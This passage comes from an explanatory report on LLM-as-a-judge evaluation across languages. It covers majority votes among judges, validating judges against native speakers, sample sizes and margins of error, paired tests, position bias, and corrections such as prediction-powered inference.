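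The judge's preferences sometimes formed cycles. These became more likely as the number of answers grew, but the reference made them less common. Averaging each answer's results still gives a usable reward in a cycle. In a cycle of three, for example, each answer wins once and loses once, so all three get 0.5.

To test the judge itself, the researchers paired the reasoning from one answer with the final result from another. They counted reasoning as correct if it had originally led to a correct result.

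| Better answer | Worse answer | Judge's accuracy with reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning and result | Wrong reasoning and result | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| Correct reasoning and result | Wrong reasoning, correct result | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct reasoning, wrong result | Wrong reasoning and result | 59.9% | 46.5% |

The reference helped when the two results differed or were both wrong, but lowered accuracy when both were correct. The judge may have relied on whether the final results matched the reference's and given less weight to the reasoning.

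Giving the judge the reference improved training only modestly. Across four tests with known answers, the model averaged 64.6% when its judge had the reference and 63.5% when it did not. The largest gain was on MT Math100, a set of translated mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 53.6% to 56.8%. Training without any judge gave 44.5% on that test, so most of the improvement there seems to come from having a judge, with or without the reference.

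The judge compared meanings, and the model did not always answer in the right language, so a developer should check the language separately. On the Telugu problems in MT Math100, accuracy was 35.9% after training with the judge and 12.6% after training without it. But the share of answers written mostly in Telugu was 68.2% with the judge and 97.2% without it. This comparison doesn't show whether the reference or some other part of the judge's feedback caused the difference.

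An English reference answer works better for mathematics than for questions with many good answers. If the question is how to decline an invitation politely in Japan, an English reference that recommends a direct refusal could lead the judge to reject a more suitable answer.

### Combining several judges

A majority vote corrects a judge's error only when most of the other judges get that item right. Suppose three judges each choose the wrong answer on 20 of 100 preference pairs. The accuracy of their majority vote depends on where the errors fall:

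| Where the errors fall | Pairs on which at least two judges are wrong | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| No two judges are wrong on the same pair | 0 | 100% |
| Errors are independent | 10.4 on average | 89.6% |
| All three are wrong on the same 20 pairs | 20 | 80% |
| Each error is shared by exactly two judges | 30 | 70% |

If the errors are independent, the probability that at least two of the three judges are right, and so that the vote is right, is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. In the last row, the 60 errors are distributed so that two judges are wrong on each affected pair. The majority is therefore wrong on 30 pairs, which is worse than a single judge.

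Adding weak judges can also make a vote less accurate than the best judge alone. If one judge is right 80% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, with independent errors, their majority vote is right 74.4% of the time. Weaker judges may also have hurt the vote in tests by Mikhailov and colleagues, where macro-F1 fell from 48.9 with the five best judges to 46.5 with nine and 45.7 with all twelve.

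Fu and Liu took the majority vote of three judges, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B. They compared the vote's consistency across languages with that of the least consistent judge, which a developer might unknowingly pick. The table also includes the most consistent judge for each task, taken from Fu and Liu's results for individual judges. All figures are Fleiss' kappa.

| Task | Yes/no: worst judge | Best judge | Vote | Grades: worst judge | Best judge | Vote |
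|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Translation | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Dialogue | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Summarisation | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

(For grades in mathematics, the paper gives 0.07 as the lowest kappa, but its own results for Aya show 0.03.)

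The vote beat the worst judge in nine of the ten comparisons but the best judge in only two, both with yes/no verdicts. Voting is therefore a useful safeguard when a developer doesn't know which judge to trust. If a test has already identified the most consistent judge, using it alone takes less computation and is often better. Because all the judged answers were correct, these results don't show whether the vote was better at rejecting wrong ones.

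Choosing judges from different companies does not guarantee different errors. With Korean rubrics, Han and Kim found an average kappa of 0.697 between models from the same company and 0.687 between models from different companies. With English rubrics, both figures were 0.745.

Disagreement among judges isn't enough to make a vote useful. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges gave the same safety verdict on English answers 74% of the time, but their alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.04, about what chance would produce. Judges that applied the same standard accurately would agree more often than chance, so a vote among these judges doesn't reflect a clear standard. The paper raises doubts about using a "jury" of LLM judges in multilingual settings.

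A developer can also translate an item into several languages, have the same judge evaluate each version and take a vote. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports that this gave unstable results. On two multilingual reasoning tests, XCOPA and Wino-X, the vote was substantially less accurate than the original judge. One likely reason is that verdicts in the judge's weaker languages can outvote a correct verdict in a stronger one.

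Yin suggests using a second judge only when the first one's verdict depends on the language. For example, if a judge prefers answer A in Hindi but answer B in the English translation, the pair would go to another model. This would cost less than having several judges evaluate everything, but it would miss any pair on which the first judge makes the same mistake in both languages.

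## How can a judge be validated for a given set of languages?

To validate a judge, a team compares its verdicts with those of native speakers, separately for each language and in the format the judge will use. A few hundred labelled pairs per language are enough to reveal a serious weakness, but too few to detect a difference of only a few points in the judge's accuracy between languages. Many published studies have validated their judges less thoroughly.

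### What 33 studies checked

Of the 33 papers reviewed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, 23 compared the judge with human judgements or gold labels in at least one language. Two tested only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight reported neither kind of check. The review's paper-by-paper table shows which languages the 23 comparisons covered:

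| Languages covered | Papers |
|---|---|
| All languages in the study | 15 |
| Some of them | 3 |
| English only | 2 |
| Not stated | 3 |

These counts don't support the review's conclusion that researchers still validate judges mostly in English alone. The review has better evidence of a gap in validation for low-resource languages, because three of the eight papers without a check evaluated answers in such languages. One used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and cited earlier work on the model's multilingual abilities. Another covered 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yoruba, and treated the judge's preferences as the correct labels. The third had three models score answers in Yoruba.

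Checking a judge in every language may still not show how well it does in each one if the results are pooled. One of the 15 papers reports a correlation of 0.948 with expert graders of exam answers, but that figure combines English and German. Papers also use different measures, including accuracy, F1, kappa and correlation, so readers can't rank the judges by these figures. Agreement can vary by criterion even within one study of summaries, where GPT-4o's kappa with people was 0.42 on gender assumptions and 0.03 on quality.

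The review makes four recommendations:

- Validate the judge in each language where it will be used.
- Keep human evaluation on at least a small subset, and report statistical confidence.
- Check whether a simpler metric would work as well. For example, chrF, which compares sequences of characters with a reference text, can help to catch answers in the wrong language variety.
- Look beyond language, since a judge may know a language well but not the culture of its speakers.

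A checklist for authors also recommends stating which languages they did not validate, trying more than one judge, and describing the annotators' language skills. The recommendations do not specify how many labels to collect or how accurate a judge must be, and both depend on how the judge will be used.

### State the use and choose the format

| Use | Format to test | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
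| Ranking chatbots | Pairs, or single scores averaged over many prompts | Agreement with the human ranking in each language |
| Filtering answers | Single scores | Shares of good and bad answers that pass the threshold |
| Selecting the best answer | The same format and number of answers as in use | Best-of-N accuracy |
| Labelling pairs for training | Pairs | Pairwise accuracy, including on close pairs |

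The team should set the required accuracy before it sees any results. It should also fix the judge's model version and prompt, because a result for one prompt may not hold for another. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three prompts in seven languages on five criteria. The same judge came first with all three prompts in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion.

### Collect labels from native speakers

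The test items should be a random sample of what the judge will evaluate in each language. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) advises teams to tune the judge on separate items. If a developer looks at the judge's errors on the test items and adjusts the prompt, accuracy on those items will overstate how well the judge works. Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, since they chose their prompts on the same comparisons they used to test the judges.

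At least two speakers should label the same items independently, and the team should measure their agreement before it looks at the judge's. If two speakers each pick the better answer 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A judge that agrees with one of them on 82% of pairs is doing as well as the other speaker, and even a perfect judge would agree on only 90%. If the speakers agree poorly, the team may need a clearer rubric. Arawjo recommends labelling everything by hand when people can't reach substantial agreement.

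Two statistical tests formalize this comparison. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator, using a modest number of labelled items. It requires the same annotators to label every item, which is hard to arrange in a large project. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each and replaces one of them with the judge's label. The test supports using the judge if agreement is not meaningfully lower with the judge's label included than with human labels alone. About 100 items are often enough, but a multilingual team would need to run the test in each language, because a pooled result could hide a failure in one of them.

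### How many pairs does each language need?

For an accuracy of p measured on n independent pairs, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 pairs and 80% accuracy, this gives 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 5.5 points either way.

| Pairs per language | Margin at 80% accuracy | Pairs for 23 languages |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 points | 1,150 |
| 100 | 7.8 points | 2,300 |
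| 200 | 5.5 points | 4,600 |
| 680 | 3.0 points | 15,640 |

The formula is less reliable for small samples. If a judge is right on 24 of 30 pairs, the formula gives an interval from 66% to 94%, while the Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for this kind of data, runs from 63% to 90%. For samples of fewer than 100 items, Arawjo also warns against most bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, because they were usually too narrow in simulations.

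The pairs also have to be independent. The 200 Hindi comparisons from Mikhailov and colleagues come from only 20 instructions, each with ten pairs. If the judge misunderstands an instruction, it may get several of that instruction's pairs wrong. If the correlation between verdicts on the same instruction is 0.1, the 200 pairs give about as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 105 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 5.5 to 7.6 points. A team with a fixed budget should collect more instructions rather than more answers to each instruction.

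### Testing many languages at once

Suppose a judge is equally accurate in 23 languages, and a team runs a separate test in each to see whether accuracy there is unusual. At the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^23 = 69%

The team can use a stricter significance level for each test. A level of 0.22% keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, but it widens the margin for 200 pairs from 5.5 to about 8.6 points, so the team will miss more real weaknesses.

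Alternatively, it can test each language at the 5% level and retest only the flagged languages on new pairs. The probability of a false alarm in both rounds for the same language is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, and the chance of this happening in at least one of 23 languages is 5.6%. This needs fewer labels than testing every language twice, but a real weakness may still go unnoticed in either round.

### Parallel items and paired tests

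A parallel pair that is hard to judge in English will often be hard in Hindi too, so the judge's verdicts in the two languages are not independent. A test for independent samples doesn't account for this and often misses real differences. A paired test uses only the items that the judge got right in one language and wrong in the other.

Here are invented results for 200 parallel pairs:

| | Right in Hindi | Wrong in Hindi | Total |
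|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 148 | 22 | 170 |
| Wrong in English | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

Accuracy is 85% in English and 78% in Hindi. A test that treats the two languages as separate samples gives a p-value of 0.07, so the 7-point gap isn't significant at the 5% level.

McNemar's test uses only the 30 pairs on which just one verdict was right. If language made no difference to accuracy, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour English or Hindi. The actual split is 22 to 8. The mid-p version of the test, which Arawjo recommends, counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives a p-value of 0.011. The 95% interval for the gap also narrows, from between −0.6 and 14.6 points to between 1.7 and 12.3 points.

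The same table can also be used to measure consistency. The judge's verdict changed on 30 of the 200 pairs (15%), about twice the accuracy gap. The rate of verdict changes across English paraphrases would give a baseline for this figure.

A paired test doesn't work for prompts written separately in each language, because the items have no match in the other languages. Those prompts still belong in the accuracy test, where the team can compare languages with a two-sample test, though part of any difference may come from the prompts rather than the judge.

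### Test score shift and order effects separately

To measure a score shift, the team has the judge score the same answers in both languages and calculates the difference for each answer. Suppose Hindi scores are 0.3 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. With 100 answers, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.8 / √100 = 0.16, so the shift is probably between 0.14 and 0.46 points. The sample needs both good and bad answers, because the shift may differ between them. If the judge is used as a filter, the team should also report how many good and bad answers pass the threshold in each language.

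A test for order effects should be run in every language and present each pair of answers in both orders. Mikhailov and colleagues scored each choice +1 if the judge picked the first answer, −1 if it picked the second and 0 for a tie, then averaged the scores over both orders. The mean for twelve judges was about 0.20 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, but only 0.07 to 0.09 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. Testing only in English would have overstated the bias in those last three languages.

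A judge can have a position-bias score near zero and still change many verdicts when the answers swap positions. Qwen3-32B scored −0.01 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.00, but Qwen kept only 68% of its verdicts after a swap, while Claude kept 87%. Teams should therefore report the share of unchanged verdicts as well as the position bias.

### Use the judge, correct it or keep human raters

Suppose a team requires an accuracy of at least 75% and tests 200 independent pairs in each of three languages:

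| Language | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 83–92% | Use the judge if it passes the other tests |
| B | 80% | 74–85% | Keep human raters until a larger test settles it |
| C | 65% | 58–71% | Keep human raters |

In language B, 300 pairs would give a lower limit just above 75% if accuracy stayed at 80%. The team should fix the size of the larger test in advance. If it keeps adding pairs until the judge passes, a weak judge may eventually pass by luck.

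If a judge's accuracy is adequate but it fails another test, a correction may be enough. Judging each pair in both orders reduces position bias, and a separate threshold for each language can offset a score shift. Mahmood and colleagues note that a shift shared by every judge requires human labels or another trusted reference, because double-centring can't detect it. Their method also needs plenty of data, because with 55 tasks they put the margin of error for their corrections at about 10 points on a 100-point scale. This margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a margin of 3 points would take about 600 tasks.

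When the goal is an average, such as a chatbot's mean grade in Hindi, a team can combine many judge scores with a smaller number of human ones. Arawjo uses a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

corrected mean = judge's mean on all answers + (human mean − judge's mean) on the labelled answers

Suppose the judge gives 1,000 Hindi answers an average score of 3.8. Native speakers give a random 100 of them an average of 3.2, while the judge's average for the same 100 is 3.7. The corrected mean is 3.8 + (3.2 − 3.7) = 3.3. This correction improves the average but doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong, so it doesn't make a weak judge safe for labelling training pairs.

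How much the judge adds depends on its correlation with the human labels, ρ:

effective labels = human labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels / all answers))

If humans label 100 of 1,000 answers and ρ² is 0.4, the estimate is as precise as one from about 156 human labels. If ρ² is 0.2, the equivalent is only about 122. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per group and a ρ² of at least 0.4, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. Since ρ can differ by language, the same judge may save a lot of human labeling in Spanish and almost none in Yoruba.

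Arawjo recommends the correction even when agreement with people is high, and gives an example from English essays on four topics. Six LLM judges scored 860 essays, and their averaged scores had a kappa of 0.66 with human ratings. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but human ratings of all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. After correction with 30 human-rated essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). The same could happen with languages instead of topics, because overall agreement doesn't show whether a judge's errors favour one group.

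Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having the judge score everything and people score a subsample large enough to detect a chosen effect. People rate more of the kinds of items on which the judge's scores predict human ratings poorly. In a multilingual project, that would usually mean more labels for the languages where the judge is weakest. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct a judge's bias with a labelled calibration set and how to divide the labels among types of response.

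### Common faults

Some teams check a judge against another judge because it is cheaper than hiring native speakers, but judges often make the same mistakes. Among the five best judges tested by Mikhailov and colleagues, when one was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family by 5 to 11 points in nine of the twelve combinations tested.

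The evidence on translated test items is mixed. Zubiaga and colleagues had professional translators correct the machine-translated Spanish and Basque versions of RECON, and found no systematic difference in how sensitive judges were to the corrections. Machine translation may therefore be good enough for choosing between judges, at least in those two languages. But the corrected items still came from English, so they don't test how a judge handles questions native speakers would ask.

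| Fault | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| An average hides one weak language | With 85% accuracy in 22 languages and 55% in one, the average is still 83.7% | Accuracy and an interval for each language |
| The test counts ties as correct | A judge is right on 60% of pairs, ties on 25% and is wrong on 15%, so its reported accuracy is 85% | Accuracy falls to 72.5% when ties count as half right and 60% when they count as wrong |
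| Only another judge checks the judge | Two judges agree on 90% of pairs because both prefer longer answers | Agreement with native speakers is much lower than agreement between the judges |
| All test items are translations | A judge does well on translated questions but misses an impolite phrase in an answer to a local one | Accuracy is lower on prompts and answers written in the language |
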